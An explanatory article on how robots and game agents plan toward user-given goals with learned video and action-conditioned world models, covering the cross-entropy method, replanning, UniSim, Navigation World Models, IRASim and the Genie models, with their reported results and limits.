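# Planning toward arbitrary goals with large pretrained video and action-conditioned world models

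## What it means to plan with a world model

A world model is a learned model that predicts an agent's next observation from its past observations and, usually, the action it takes. The agent may be a robot arm, a car or a character in a game. Planning with such a model means testing possible actions in the model, then carrying out the ones whose predicted result comes closest to a goal. Engineers can train the model once, without knowing what goals it will be used for, and a user can state a goal when the system is already running. Since 2023, researchers have trained world models on very large collections of video, hoping that one model will work for many kinds of goals.

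Robots planned long before world models were learned from data. In the standard approach, engineers build the model by hand, in stages. Finn and Levine (2016), in *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*, describe a robot that has to push a cup of coffee across a table. Its software picks the cup out of the sensor data, fits a three-dimensional shape to it, estimates its physical properties and runs a physics simulator to choose the push. A small error in estimating the amount of liquid or the friction can make the robot push too high and spill the coffee. A learned world model replaces these stages with a single network trained on recordings of what happened when robots moved.

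### Predicting what an action will do

Planning requires knowing which future follows from which action, so a network that only continues a video is of little use. Given a frame with a gripper next to a cup, such a network may predict that the gripper pushes the cup or draws back, and both are plausible. An action-conditioned network takes the agent's actions as input along with the images, so different actions give different predicted futures. It estimates p(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ), the probability of the next observation oₜ₊₁ given the present observation oₜ and the action aₜ.

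An "action" can be a motor command or something more abstract. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026), a tutorial for roboticists, orders the options from concrete to abstract: commands to the joints or gripper, camera movements through a scene, "latent actions" that a network infers from video without any record of actions, and instructions in words. The choice largely determines what the model is useful for. A model that takes motor commands can predict the physical result of a particular command, which a robot needs when it searches for its next movement. A model that takes the words "clean the table" can show how the cleaning might go, but not what a turn of the wrist would do.

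Models also differ in what they predict. Some predict the pixels of the coming frames. Others predict in a feature space, made up of the vectors that an encoder network computes from images, and never generate the images themselves. In both cases, the planner can predict several steps ahead by feeding each prediction back into the model with the next action. The resulting chain of predictions is called a rollout, and the number of steps is the horizon. Every step after the first starts from a prediction instead of an observation, so errors can build up.

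### The goal enters through the cost

A rollout tells the planner what would happen. To choose, the planner also needs a number for how far each outcome lies from what the user wants, and this number is the cost. Planning then means solving

a₁\*, …, a_T\* = argmin C(ŝ_T, g), with ŝ_T = F(s₀, a₁, …, a_T).

Here s₀ is the present situation, F is the world model, T is the horizon, and ŝ_T is the situation the model predicts after the actions a₁ to a_T. C is the cost of that situation given the goal g, and "argmin" means the action sequence with the lowest cost. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, call the cost an "energy". They feed a photograph of the desired outcome through the model's encoder and measure the distance between the photograph's features and the predicted ones. Other planners sum a cost over every step of the rollout, or add penalties for things the robot should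 avoid on the way.

In this formula, g appears only in C. A new goal changes how the predicted futures are ranked but not the futures themselves, so a world model can serve goals that nobody had in mind during training. A policy, a network that maps observations directly to actions, does not separate predicting futures from ranking them. Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embodied AI Agents* that a policy trained by copying demonstrations can only imitate what was in them, and that one trained by trial and error needs real attempts and a reward signal, both of which are hard to obtain in the physical world. However, a world model needs a planner or some other decision-making component to control a robot.

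### Searching for the actions

A planner can't score every possible action sequence, so it has to sample. The cross-entropy method (CEM) is a simple, widely used way to do this. It draws a batch of action sequences at random, runs each through the model, keeps the few whose predicted outcomes score best, and draws the next batch from a bell curve fitted to those few. After some rounds, the batches usually converge on a good plan.

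In a simple one-dimensional, one-step example of the procedure, a gripper is at position 0 on a rail, and the world model predicts that its new position will be the old position plus the action. The planner samples five actions, and the cost of each is the distance between the predicted position and the goal.

| Sampled move (cm) | Predicted position (cm) | Cost if the goal is at 10 | Cost if the goal is at 4 |
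|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 12 | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| 15 | 15 | 5 | 11 |

Suppose the planner keeps the best two moves. For a goal at 10, these are 8 and 12, so the planner samples the next round around their mean, 10. For a goal at 4, they are 2 and 5, so it samples around 3.5, and another round or two can bring the mean closer to 4. The spread of the samples also shrinks, from a standard deviation of about 4.7 cm for the five moves to 2 cm for the pair 8 and 12. Changing the goal does not change the model, so the first two columns of the table are the same for both goals.

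A real gripper rarely moves as the model predicts. Suppose the goal is 10 cm away and the plan is two moves of 5 cm, but the gripper covers only nine tenths of each commanded distance, which the model does not capture. In open-loop execution, the robot carries out the whole plan without observing its position again and ends at 9 cm. In closed-loop execution, it makes the first move, observes that it is at 4.5 cm, and plans again from there. The new plan is a move of 5.5 cm, which takes it to 9.45 cm, and one more round takes it to about 9.95 cm. The model is still just as wrong, but each new plan starts from the observed position and so corrects for the error that has built up. Engineers call this replanning, or model predictive control (MPC). Usually the planner looks several steps ahead, executes only the first action and discards the rest.

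Replanning cannot undo a first move that knocks the cup off the table, and it makes the robot wait for each search to finish before taking its next step.

### Robots that planned by predicting video

Finn and Levine combined these parts on a real robot. Ten arms made 50,000 pushes in bins of assorted objects, using random commands, and a network learned from the recordings, without human labels, to predict how each part of the image would move under a given series of commands. The user set a goal by marking a pixel on an object and the place where it should go. CEM then searched for the commands most likely to bring the pixel there. It used four rounds of 40 samples for the first plan, keeping the best ten each time, and one round of 20 samples at each later step. The horizon was three steps, about 800 milliseconds, and the robot received a new command roughly every 200 milliseconds.

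On pushing tasks with objects that were absent from the training data, the marked pixel started an average of 5.10 pixels from its goal and ended 2.52 pixels away, in images of 64 by 64 pixels. The best of the simpler methods, which steered the gripper along the line to the goal and corrected its aim as it went, left the pixel 3.19 pixels away. This lead was modest, came from ten tasks, and was smaller than the spread within each method's results. Finn and Levine wanted to find out whether a model trained on raw video alone had learned enough physics to be useful, and they did not claim high accuracy.

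A planner can fail because the model is wrong about the world or because the cost function no longer measures what the user wanted. Both happened in these experiments. In one case, the model mispredicted a push, so the robot pushed an empty bottle too near its centre of mass and the bottle slid instead of turning. In another, the arm passed in front of the object and the marked pixel ended up on the arm, so the planner moved the arm to the goal and left the object behind.

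Two years later, *Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018) extended the method and showed how useful it is to keep the model separate from the cost function. A user could specify a goal by marking pixels to be moved, by marking pixels and adding a goal image, or by supplying a handful of pictures of successful outcomes, from which a classifier learned to recognize success. The tasks were more varied than in earlier work. The robot pushed objects around obstacles, put things on plates and folded shorts, although the only cloth in the model's training videos had been towels. In a test of a single model on ten hard pushing and grasping tasks and six cloth-folding tasks, 75% of trials ended within 15 pixels of the goal, compared with 18.75% for a hand-written routine that grasped at the marked point, lifted and carried. Both ran open-loop to keep the comparison fair, though the routine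 was a weak baseline.

Ebert and colleagues also tested whether tracking the object with new camera images improved the planner's success rate. In pushes of 15 cm, the success rate was 83% with every tracking method. In pushes of 30 cm, the planner succeeded in 20% of cases when it relied on the model's earlier predictions of the object's position, and in 66% when a second network located the object in each new image.

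The training data also limited what the robots could plan, even when the cost could express the goal. With purely random arm movements, the robots almost never picked anything up, so the model predicted grasps poorly and the search rarely found one. Ebert and colleagues therefore added a reflex that closed the gripper whenever it came near the table, after which about a fifth of the recordings with rigid objects contained some sort of grasp.

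### LeCun's proposal and the turn to pretraining

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, turned the same division of labour into a general design for intelligent machines. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes six modules, including a perception module, a world model, a cost module and an actor. The actor proposes sequences of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module computes what LeCun's April 2022 slides call "discomfort". A configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand. Every module is meant to be differentiable, so that a planner could compute how to change an action to lower the cost, instead of guessing as CEM does. In the resulting cycle, as summarized by Fung and colleagues, also at Meta, the planner rolls the model forward under candidate actions, scores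 the futures, executes the first step of the lowest-cost plan, then observes and plans again.

LeCun's design needed a world model that covered much more than a bin of objects, and robots cannot easily collect the data to train one. Even 50,000 pushes teach a network only about pushing. The internet holds an enormous amount of video of people pouring, folding, driving and dropping things, but these videos do not record the commands a robot would need to issue to do the same. The hope behind pretraining, as Assran and colleagues describe it, is that a model can learn most of what it needs about the world by observation, and then require only a little robot data to learn what the robot's own actions do. For V-JEPA 2, they used more than a million hours of internet video and less than 62 hours of robot recordings.

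Realistic predictions do not establish that a model is useful for planning. Assran and colleagues criticize earlier work on large action-conditioned video generators for mostly judging how faithful and realistic the videos were, with limited results on robots. They suspect that one reason was the computation needed to generate video during planning. In 2025, Fung and colleagues considered it unclear whether such generators could control agents on tasks they had not been specifically trained for.

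### Three uses of the same kind of model

Writers often speak of "planning" for three quite different ways of using a predictive model, and the difference affects what a good result proves.

Searching over actions is the method described so far. The planner proposes actions, the model predicts their consequences, and the cost picks the winner.

A second approach generates the desired future directly. A video model takes the current image and a description of the task and generates a video of the task being done. An inverse-dynamics model, which infers the action that leads from one observation to the next, then converts the video into robot commands. Zhang and colleagues call this "imagine-then-execute" and note the advantage that the video model can learn from ordinary video, so only the smaller inverse-dynamics model needs recordings with actions. However, errors in the video carry over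 into the commands. The video model is also conditioned on the goal, and the basic version does not compare alternative courses of action. Some systems merge the two networks into a world-action model, which predicts both future observations and the corresponding robot actions.

Researchers can also use the model to train a policy. They let the policy act inside the model, where mistakes do no damage, and improve it using the simulated results, as was done with the video generator UniSim. Once trained, the policy runs without the model. This makes it fast, but it may need more training for a new kind of goal. Planning takes more computation at every step, but Fung and colleagues expect it to handle situations outside the training data better.

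Only searching over actions counts as planning by search. When a robot succeeds by copying a generated video, its success shows that the video was feasible and that the inverse-dynamics model could follow it, but not that the video model can distinguish good actions from bad ones. Search relies heavily on that ability because it scores many candidate actions and executes the one with the best predicted result. Model exploitation occurs when a planner selects actions that look good only because the model mispredicts their results. In the toy example, if the model wrongly predicted that a move of 15 cm would end exactly at 10, the planner would rank that move above every other and drive the gripper past the goal.

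## Choosing a model that generates video: UniSim and its successors

*Learning Interactive Real-World Simulators* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniSim, a world model meant to cover far more scenes and actions than a bin of objects offers. UniSim takes an image and an action and generates a short video of the result. The action can be an instruction such as "open the drawer", a motor command or a turn of the camera. Yang and colleagues used UniSim to train policies but did not search over actions with it. Other researchers later did that with narrower models, including Navigation World Models for mobile robots and IRASim for robot arms.

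### Fourteen datasets, one format for actions

No existing dataset covered everything such a model needed to learn. Captioned images contain a huge variety of objects but no movement, while robot recordings contain exact motor commands but few scenes. Yang and colleagues therefore trained UniSim on 14 datasets together.

| Source | Examples | Share of training mixture | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
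| Simulators | 161,000 | 15% | Many actions, cheaply labelled |
| Real robots | 645,000 | 25% | Motor commands and their results |
| Videos of human activity | 3.7 million | 35% | People handling objects |
| Panoramic scans of buildings | 3.5 million | 10% | Camera turns |
| Captioned internet images | 800 million | 10% | Variety of objects and scenes |
| Internet video | 13 million | 5% | Events described in words |

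Each dataset in UniSim's training mix had a sampling weight of 0.05 or 0.1, chosen without careful tuning. Sampling in proportion to dataset size would have made images about 97% of the training examples.

The datasets recorded actions in different ways, or not at all. Yang and colleagues turned the labels of the human videos into text and encoded all text as vectors with T5, a language model. They sorted each motor command into one of 4,096 bins and appended the result to the text vectors. For the building scans, they cut moving views out of the panoramas and derived actions such as "turn left" from the difference between two camera positions. They treated each still image as a one-frame video, with its caption as the action.

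The model still generated poor videos for small datasets. Adding the dataset's name to the action improved the videos for a simulator with only about 700 examples, but it made the model generalize worse to other settings. It also doesn't suit planning in a new setting, such as an unfamiliar kitchen, because the robot has no correct dataset name to supply.

Yang and colleagues also measured how much the internet data helped, using the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of generated and real videos and is lower when they are more alike. The model scored 211 when trained on the full mixture, 308 without the internet data, and 220 on internet data alone. Adding the robot and human-activity recordings to the internet data barely improved FVD, but the model trained without them failed to simulate actions such as "uncover bottle". A model can therefore have a good FVD even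 when its videos don't follow the actions, which is the failure that matters most to a planner.

### From an action to the next frames

UniSim estimates p(oₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), the distribution of the next 16 frames oₜ given the last four frames hₜ₋₁ and the action aₜ₋₁.

UniSim is a diffusion model. During training, Yang and colleagues added random noise to real video frames, and the network learned to predict the noise from the noisy frames, the history and the action. To generate a video, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each of 256 steps. The base network generates video at only 24 by 40 pixels, and two more networks enlarge it to 192 by 320. In one rollout, the model simulated eight instructions in a row, and an orange and a can that had gone into a drawer were still in it at the end.

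A network that sees the recent frames may simply continue the video and pay little attention to the action. To counter this, Yang and colleagues used a technique called classifier-free guidance. The network predicts the noise twice, with the action and without it, and the model combines the two predictions:

ε̂ = (1 + η) ε(o, k | h, a) − η ε(o, k | h).

Here ε is the network's noise prediction, o the noisy frames, k the denoising step, and η the strength of the guidance. The formula takes the prediction made with the action and adds η times the difference between it and the prediction made without the action. If the network predicts 0.5 for some pixel with the action and 0.4 without it, then η = 2 gives 0.7. This makes the action's effect easier to see in the video, but it can also make an uncertain result, such as a grasp that works only half the time, look more certain to a planner than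 the training data justify.

UniSim has 5.6 billion parameters and took 20 days to train on 512 of Google's TPU-v3 chips. Making the model larger improved its video, but by less each time. FVD, for which lower is better, fell from 278 to 225 between 500 million and 1.6 billion parameters, but only to 211 at 5.6 billion, which Yang and colleagues call "slightly disappointing".

### Policies trained on generated video

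Yang and colleagues tested UniSim mainly on Language Table, a setup in which a robot arm pushes coloured blocks around a table. The available recordings were short and usually showed one block being moved, so a policy trained on them had no examples of longer rearrangements. Yang and colleagues used UniSim to generate 10,000 longer videos by running three to five scripted instructions in succession, and labelled each video with its last frame as the goal. They then trained a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, on these videos to output the instructions that lead from a starting image to a goal image.

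The test goals had three or four blocks in new places. After five instructions, the policy trained on UniSim's videos had reduced the distance between the moved blocks and their targets by 34%, compared with 11% for the policy trained on the original recordings. Yang and colleagues measured this in a conventional simulator that tracks the position of every block, so errors in UniSim could not inflate the score. But there were only five runs, with a standard error of 13 percentage points for each policy. The baseline had also never been trained on tasks with several steps, so the comparison mostly shows that a video model can easily provide longer training examples.

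In the second experiment, a policy practised inside UniSim by reinforcement learning. It began as a copy of human demonstrations, then issued motor commands, received generated frames in return and adjusted itself to collect more reward. Because UniSim outputs only video, the reward had to come from the images. Yang and colleagues trained a network on the demonstrations to estimate d(o, g), the number of steps left until the task g is complete when the camera sees o. The reward for a step was

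r = −C [d(oₜ₊₁, g) − d(oₜ, g)], with C = 0.05.

If the estimate falls from 30 steps to 27, the policy receives a reward of 0.15, and if the estimate rises, the policy loses reward. This rewards progress long before the task is finished and works for any instruction the network can interpret. But because the demonstrations ended in success, the network was trained on few examples of failure.

Reinforcement learning raised the policy's success rate from 0.58 to 0.81 over 48 tasks, and from 0.12 to 0.71 on tasks such as "point to blue block", which had few demonstrations. These figures are weak evidence because Yang and colleagues trained the policy in UniSim and then judged its success from videos that UniSim generated. If the policy had learned to exploit UniSim's errors, the test would have counted the results as successes. They also ran the policy on a real robot without further training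 and showed it completing tasks such as moving a blue cube to a green circle, but reported no real-world success rate.

*Ctrl-World* (2025) extends this use of a video model with one that predicts several camera views at once, including the view from the robot's wrist, and uses the robot's pose to retrieve relevant earlier frames. The paper uses successful attempts generated inside the model to fine-tune π0.5-DROID, an existing robot policy, which then does better on tasks with unfamiliar objects and new instructions.

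### What UniSim's errors would do to a planner

In principle a planner could search over UniSim's actions, but Yang and colleagues report several limits that would affect such a search.

UniSim does not reject impossible actions. Given the instruction "wash hands" for a tabletop robot, it generated video in which the table turned into a sink, or the view moved away and a sink appeared. A person would notice, but a planner compares only costs. Suppose the goal is a photograph of a sponge on the table and there is no sponge in the room. If UniSim generates one in response to "pick up the sponge", that instruction will get the lowest cost.

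The model also uses only a few frames of history, so it retains nothing from earlier frames. If an apple is placed in a drawer, the model may generate an empty drawer when it is opened again. A planner asked to put the apple on the table might then reject the correct plan. It could also send an arm through a vase that left the view some time ago, because the rollout would not show the collision.

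Forces are a different problem because the video doesn't record them. Gripping a stationary cup lightly or hard produces the same frames, so the planner assigns both grips the same cost. It can favor the grip that will hold the cup only if its rollout extends to the moment when the cup slips or cracks and the model predicts this correctly.

UniSim learned mostly from four types of robot, and Yang and colleagues expect it to generalize poorly to others. Broad data did help with the robots it was trained on. A version trained only on recordings from one robot project failed in about half of its long simulations.

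Later models still have these problems. In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 200 works published up to June 2026 and found that hallucination still affects almost all generative world models. They also describe models in which the same action has different visible effects at different times, so the ranking of two candidate plans could depend partly on chance. Only six of the 163 papers that implemented a model gave programs a way to read an object's state or a physical parameter while the model runs. With the other models, a planner must infer an object's position from a generated image.

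### Navigation World Models: comparing the last frame with the goal

Searching over generated video is easier in navigation, because a wheeled robot has few controls and most changes in the image come from the robot's own movement. In *Navigation World Models*, Bar, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a one-billion-parameter diffusion model on recordings from several robots, including about 40 hours of outdoor driving (the RECON dataset) and more than 75 hours of a Roomba moving among people indoors (HuRoN).

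An action in this model has three parts: a movement in the plane, a rotation, and a time shift of up to 16 seconds forward or back. The time shift lets the model jump to a later view without generating the frames in between. But the model could then learn where robots usually are after four seconds and ignore the movement. To reduce this risk, Bar and colleagues trained on four different target times for each starting frame. They then checked the result by removing each input, and found that the model clearly uses the movement. For predictions four seconds ahead, the LPIPS difference from the real frame (a measure of how different the two images look) was 0.295 with both inputs, 0.318 with the movement alone and 0.760 with the time alone.

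The user supplies a photograph taken at the destination. The planner rolls out each candidate path, compares the last generated frame with the photograph by LPIPS, and adds a large penalty for any forbidden action or unsafe state. Because the model's output is random, the planner runs each candidate three times and averages the scores.

Bar and colleagues kept the search small. They used the cross-entropy method with a single round of 120 candidates, which amounts to sampling once and keeping the best. They assumed that the robot travels in a straight line for two seconds and turns at the end, so the search had to find only three numbers, two for the end point and one for the turn. They also set the centre and width of the sampling distribution separately for each dataset. Even so, one plan required 2,880 generated frames, because each of the 120 candidates was run three times at eight frames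 per run.

They compared this search with two navigation policies, GNM and NoMaD, and with a rule of always driving forward. They also tried a mixed method, in which NoMaD proposes 32 paths and the world model picks the one whose last frame is most similar to the goal. The table gives the average distance between the chosen path and the path the robot took in the recording, so lower is better.

| Method | RECON | SCAND | TartanDrive | HuRoN |
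|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forward | 1.92 | 2.97 | 5.75 | 4.14 |
| GNM | 1.87 | 2.12 | 6.65 | 3.71 |
| NoMaD | 1.95 | 2.24 | 6.32 | 3.73 |
| NoMaD, best of 32 | 1.79 | 2.19 | 6.25 | 3.68 |
| Search with the world model | 1.13 | 1.28 | 5.63 | 4.12 |

On RECON and SCAND, searching with the world model cut the error by about 40% compared with the better of the two policies. On TartanDrive, which is mostly straight off-road driving, it barely beat the rule of always going forward. On HuRoN, it did worse than both policies. Bar and colleagues say their model struggles to predict pedestrians, which may partly explain this, but SCAND has pedestrians too and the search did well there.

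Selecting among NoMaD's proposals helped only slightly. The world model can find the best of 32 paths, but all 32 come from the same policy and may share its mistakes.

These scores measure agreement with a recording, so a path that reaches the destination by another route counts as an error. No robot drove the planned paths. The tests also cover only two seconds of travel, in environments that appeared in the model's training data.

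The search also allows constraints that were absent from training. Bar and colleagues made the robot move forward for five steps before turning, or turn before advancing, by setting the forbidden movements to zero in every candidate. Turning first barely increased the final position error, while moving forward first increased it by 0.36. A policy such as NoMaD offers no way to add such a constraint after training.

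In unfamiliar places, the model's generated frames slowly turn into scenes like those in its training data, a failure that a planner could not easily detect. The image difference after four seconds was 0.658 in Stanford buildings that the model had never seen, compared with 0.295 on RECON. Adding 908 hours of ordinary first-person video, without any record of movements, reduced the Stanford figure only to 0.652 and worsened the RECON figure to 0.368. The Stanford improvement is a benefit of unlabelled video, as Bar and colleagues say, but it is very small compared with the gap that remains.

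Speed was the other obstacle. Simulating a single four-second path took 30.3 seconds on one graphics card. Halving the number of frames cut this to 14.7 seconds, and training a faster version of the model, with 6 denoising steps instead of 250, cut it to 0.4 seconds. Bar and colleagues conclude that the model could run in real time if the hardware simulates all the candidates in parallel.

Some later work on navigation avoids ranking candidate paths. Chen et al. (2026), in *Pondering the Way*, object that ranking depends on whether the candidates include a good path and on how many rollouts the robot can compute, and that it takes a lot of computation over long distances. Their model takes the goal image as an input and generates the path and the views along it together. *NavWAM* (2026) does something similar with Cosmos Predict2, a pretrained video model.

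### IRASim: choosing among a robot arm's proposals

Robot arms need more precision, since a gripper that closes a centimetre too early misses the object. *IRASim* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trains a diffusion model with 679 million parameters to generate video from a first frame and a sequence of arm movements. A command to a typical arm has seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Training requires only videos with the matching commands, so failed attempts are useful too.

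IRASim's main design change is to give each frame its own command, which adjusts the network's internal values while it generates that frame. A text-to-video model usually condenses its prompt into a description that applies to the whole clip. If a sequence of 15 commands went in the same way, the network would have to infer which command belongs to which frame.

The final version of *IRASim* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two designs by PSNR, which measures how closely the generated pixels match the real ones (higher is better). On Language Table, one command per frame scored 28.8, compared with 23.9 for a single description of the whole sequence. On two other robot datasets, one command per frame scored only about half a point higher.

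In the same experiments on Language Table, an older video model called LVDM had a much better FVD than IRASim, 24 against 48, but a slightly lower PSNR. LVDM's videos were more typical of the dataset, while IRASim's were closer to what had happened after those particular commands. Zhu and colleagues treat the second property as more important, and it also matters more for planning. *DreamX-Phi 1.0* (2026), a robot model built on the pretrained video generator Wan2.2, starts from the observation that even a rollout with the correct arm movement can get the scene's geometry or the handled object wrong.

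For planning, Zhu and colleagues combined IRASim with a diffusion policy, a network that can propose many different movements for the same image. IRASim generates a video of each proposed movement, and the robot executes the one with the best predicted result. They tested this on Push-T, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target outline. The score is the overlap between block and outline as a share of the area they cover together, so 1 is a perfect fit. The policy scored 0.637 alone and 0.961 with IRASim. Performance rose as the robot used more computation on proposals. Zhu and colleagues also report improvements on real robots.

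Much of this success depends on the policy. *Inference-Time Enhancement of Generative Robot Policies via Predictive World Modeling* (2025) also used a diffusion policy and an image-predicting world model on Push-T. Without the policy, the cross-entropy method, a related sampling method called MPPI, and gradient search all had success rates below 0.2. Combining the policy with the world model did consistently much better. Most random pushes miss the block or turn it the wrong way, so a search without the policy wastes nearly all its rollouts.

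The policy's proposals also limit which goals the planner can reach. A policy that has learned to push a T-shaped block onto one outline will propose pushes suited to that outline. If the user wants the block somewhere else, the world model can still rank the proposals correctly, but all of them may be poor.

Generating the videos is slow. *DriftWorld* (2026) reports that IRASim takes about 1.1 seconds per frame. At that rate, generating 50 proposals of 15 frames each, one after another, would take almost 14 minutes. DriftWorld is a faster video model that ranks 50 proposals at each step on Push-T. It improved two diffusion policies, one trained for longer than the other, and gave better final overlap than the earlier world models in its comparison.

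Gains as large as those on Push-T are not typical of wider sets of tasks. In *EmbodiedSkills*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three separately trained models, which predict features instead of video, to select among five proposals from existing robot policies. Success rose from 76.28% to 78.64% on MetaWorld, a collection of 50 simulated manipulation tasks, and from 33.94% to 36.83% on the pick-and-place tasks of CLIPort. Their method differs from IRASim in so many ways that it is unclear how much of the difference in gains comes from the tasks, the small number of proposals or the use of features.

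## Choosing a playable world: the Genie models and agents given goals inside them

UniSim learned from videos paired with a description or a record of the action, but most internet video has neither. A researcher interviewed in *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds* recalls the lack of action labels as the main obstacle for Genie, Google DeepMind's series of world models. The first Genie learned a set of controls from the videos themselves. Later versions generate 3D worlds that a person or a program can move around in, and the lab has placed its own game-playing agents inside them with goals to pursue.

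### Learning the controls from unlabelled video

*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) trained the first model on 30,000 hours of internet video of 2D platform games, in which a character runs and jumps through a scene viewed from the side. The model has three parts. A tokenizer compresses the video into tokens, each chosen from a list of 1,024, so that the rest of the system can predict tokens instead of pixels. A latent action model represents the change between one frame and the next as an action. A dynamics model, which has 10.1 billion of the 10.7 billion parameters, predicts the next frame's tokens from the earlier tokens and the action.

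The controls come from the latent action model. During training, its encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame, and turns the change into a vector. The model replaces this vector with the nearest of eight stored vectors, or codes. A decoder then predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and this code. The code carries only three bits, far too few to describe the next frame itself. The decoder can copy the background from the earlier frames, but they don't show whether the character is about to jump, so the encoder lowers the prediction error most by putting that information in the code.

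After training, Bruce and colleagues discard the encoder and the decoder and keep the eight codes. The player supplies a starting image and picks a code, numbered 0 to 7, the dynamics model generates the next frame, and the player picks again. The player isn't told what the codes do, and Bruce and colleagues compare working this out to learning the buttons on a new controller. They found that each code had much the same effect from one scene to another, and that some codes meant left, right, jump and do nothing.

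They measured how strongly the codes control the video with

ΔₜPSNR = PSNR(xₜ, x̂ₜ) − PSNR(xₜ, x̂′ₜ).

Here xₜ is the real frame, x̂ₜ is the frame generated with codes inferred from the real video, and x̂′ₜ is the frame generated with random codes. If the codes did nothing, the difference would be about zero. On platform games, it was 1.91 when the latent action model worked from pixels and 1.33 when it worked from tokens. The token version had a slightly better FVD, 38.8 against 40.1, so the more realistic video was again less controllable. The measure shows that the codes steer the video, but not that they match the buttons the original player pressed, because the encoder infers the codes from the same frames the model then has to reproduce.

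### Matching the codes to real actions

Searching over eight codes is easy. A planner could try all 512 sequences of three codes, although this would take around 26 minutes at Genie's speed of about one frame per second. But if the best sequence is 5, 5, 2, the planner can't execute it directly, because a game controller has no button for code 5 and a robot's motors need numerical commands. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes Genie's latent control as an abstract factor in how the scene develops, which does not correspond to a physical action. The planner therefore has to find out which real action produces the change that each code stands for.

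Bruce and colleagues did this in CoinRun, a platform game used to test learning agents. They used the trained latent action model to infer a code for each step in videos of an expert playing, then trained a policy to predict that code from the frames. Next, they inferred codes for a small set of recordings that included the expert's real actions, and listed the real actions that occurred with each code. To play, the policy predicts a code and looks up a real action in the list. With only 200 labelled samples, it solved as many levels as a policy trained directly on the expert's real actions.

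This is good evidence that the codes are consistent, because the lookup ignores what is on the screen. But the policy was copying an expert and didn't use the dynamics model to choose its actions. A planner that executes a whole sequence needs the codes to match real actions more closely. If code 5 goes with "right" in 90% of the labelled samples and with "right and jump" in the rest, and the other codes are about as reliable, then every action in a ten-step plan will be correct only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Replanning would help, unless the mistake can't be undone, such as a wrong jump that lands the character in a pit.

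Matching codes to commands is harder for a robot arm, whose commands are continuous numbers instead of buttons. Bruce and colleagues trained a separate model with 2.5 billion parameters on robot videos, ignoring the recorded commands. Its codes included down, up and left, and it generated video of a bag of chips changing shape as the arm handled it. But "down" does not specify how far or how hard. Using more codes improved the model but made it harder for people and agents to play. A code can also stand for something the agent didn't do, such as the camera scrolling, if that best predicts the next frame. Bruce and colleagues did not use these codes to control a robot.

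### From one frame per second to real time

*Genie 2* takes ordinary keyboard and mouse actions, so any agent that can play a computer game can use it without a lookup table to translate its actions. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) do not explain how the model learned which key produces which movement, saying only that they trained it on a large video dataset. Genie 2 is a diffusion model that generates 3D scenes frame by frame, and it uses the same guidance technique as UniSim to strengthen the effect of actions on what it generates.

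| Model | Starting input | Controls | Speed | Length of interaction | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 1 (February 2024) | Image | Eight learned codes | About 1 frame per second | Not stated | 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of play |
| Genie 2 (December 2024) | Image | Keyboard and mouse | Real time only in a lower-quality version | Up to a minute, with most clips 10 to 20 seconds | Not stated |
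| Genie 3 (August 2025) | Text or image | Keyboard and mouse to move, text to change the scene | 24 frames per second at 720p | A few minutes | Up to about one minute |
| Genie 4 (October 2026) | Text or image | Keyboard and mouse to move, text to change the scene | Real time, frame rate not stated | A few minutes | Not stated |

Press reports about these models often confuse the last two columns. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) say in *Genie 3* that a user can interact with a world for a few minutes and that the model's visual memory reaches back up to one minute. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind’s Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* distinguishes the two, while Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated* says that several minutes pass before the model starts producing artifacts. For Genie 4, The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s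 new world model that can simulate humans* reports a consistent scene for up to two minutes, "double its predecessor's limit". Genie 3 already ran for longer than one minute, so the doubling makes sense only if it refers to memory. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* reports a few minutes of interaction, as for Genie 3, and gives no figure for memory.

Genie 3's stated memory is shorter than the time it can keep generating frames, and the memory limit matters more to an agent with a goal. Suppose the agent passes a toolbox, spends 90 seconds looking for a key and comes back. Genie 3 can still generate frames, but the toolbox is beyond its stated memory. The agent may find an empty shelf because of the model's error, not its own.

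Real-time generation is also slow for planning. With a model that runs in real time, the Navigation World Models planner would take 12 minutes to make a single plan if it ran its two-second candidates one after another. A person can play comfortably at that speed, but planning by search requires many copies running at once or a much faster model.

Each version broadened the controls, but mostly for the user rather than the agent. In Genie 2, a character can open doors, burst balloons and shoot barrels of explosives. Genie 3 added "promptable world events", which let the user type a change, such as rain or a new character, while the world is running. Parker-Holder and Fruchter note that the agent does not necessarily perform these events itself and can directly perform only a limited range of actions. In Genie 4's published clips, people still used the keyboard and mouse to move and control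 the camera, and text to control everything else.

### SIMA has the goal and Genie simulates the actions

Google DeepMind tests these worlds with SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), a policy that follows written instructions in 3D games. It receives the image on the screen and operates a virtual keyboard and mouse. For Genie 2, DeepMind generated a forest with two cabins from a single image and told SIMA to open the red door in one run and the blue door in another. In a cave with three archways, it told SIMA to go up the stairs, to go where the plants are, or to take the middle door. These goals are arbitrary in the sense used here because nobody trained Genie 2 for any of them, and all three cave instructions used the same starting image.

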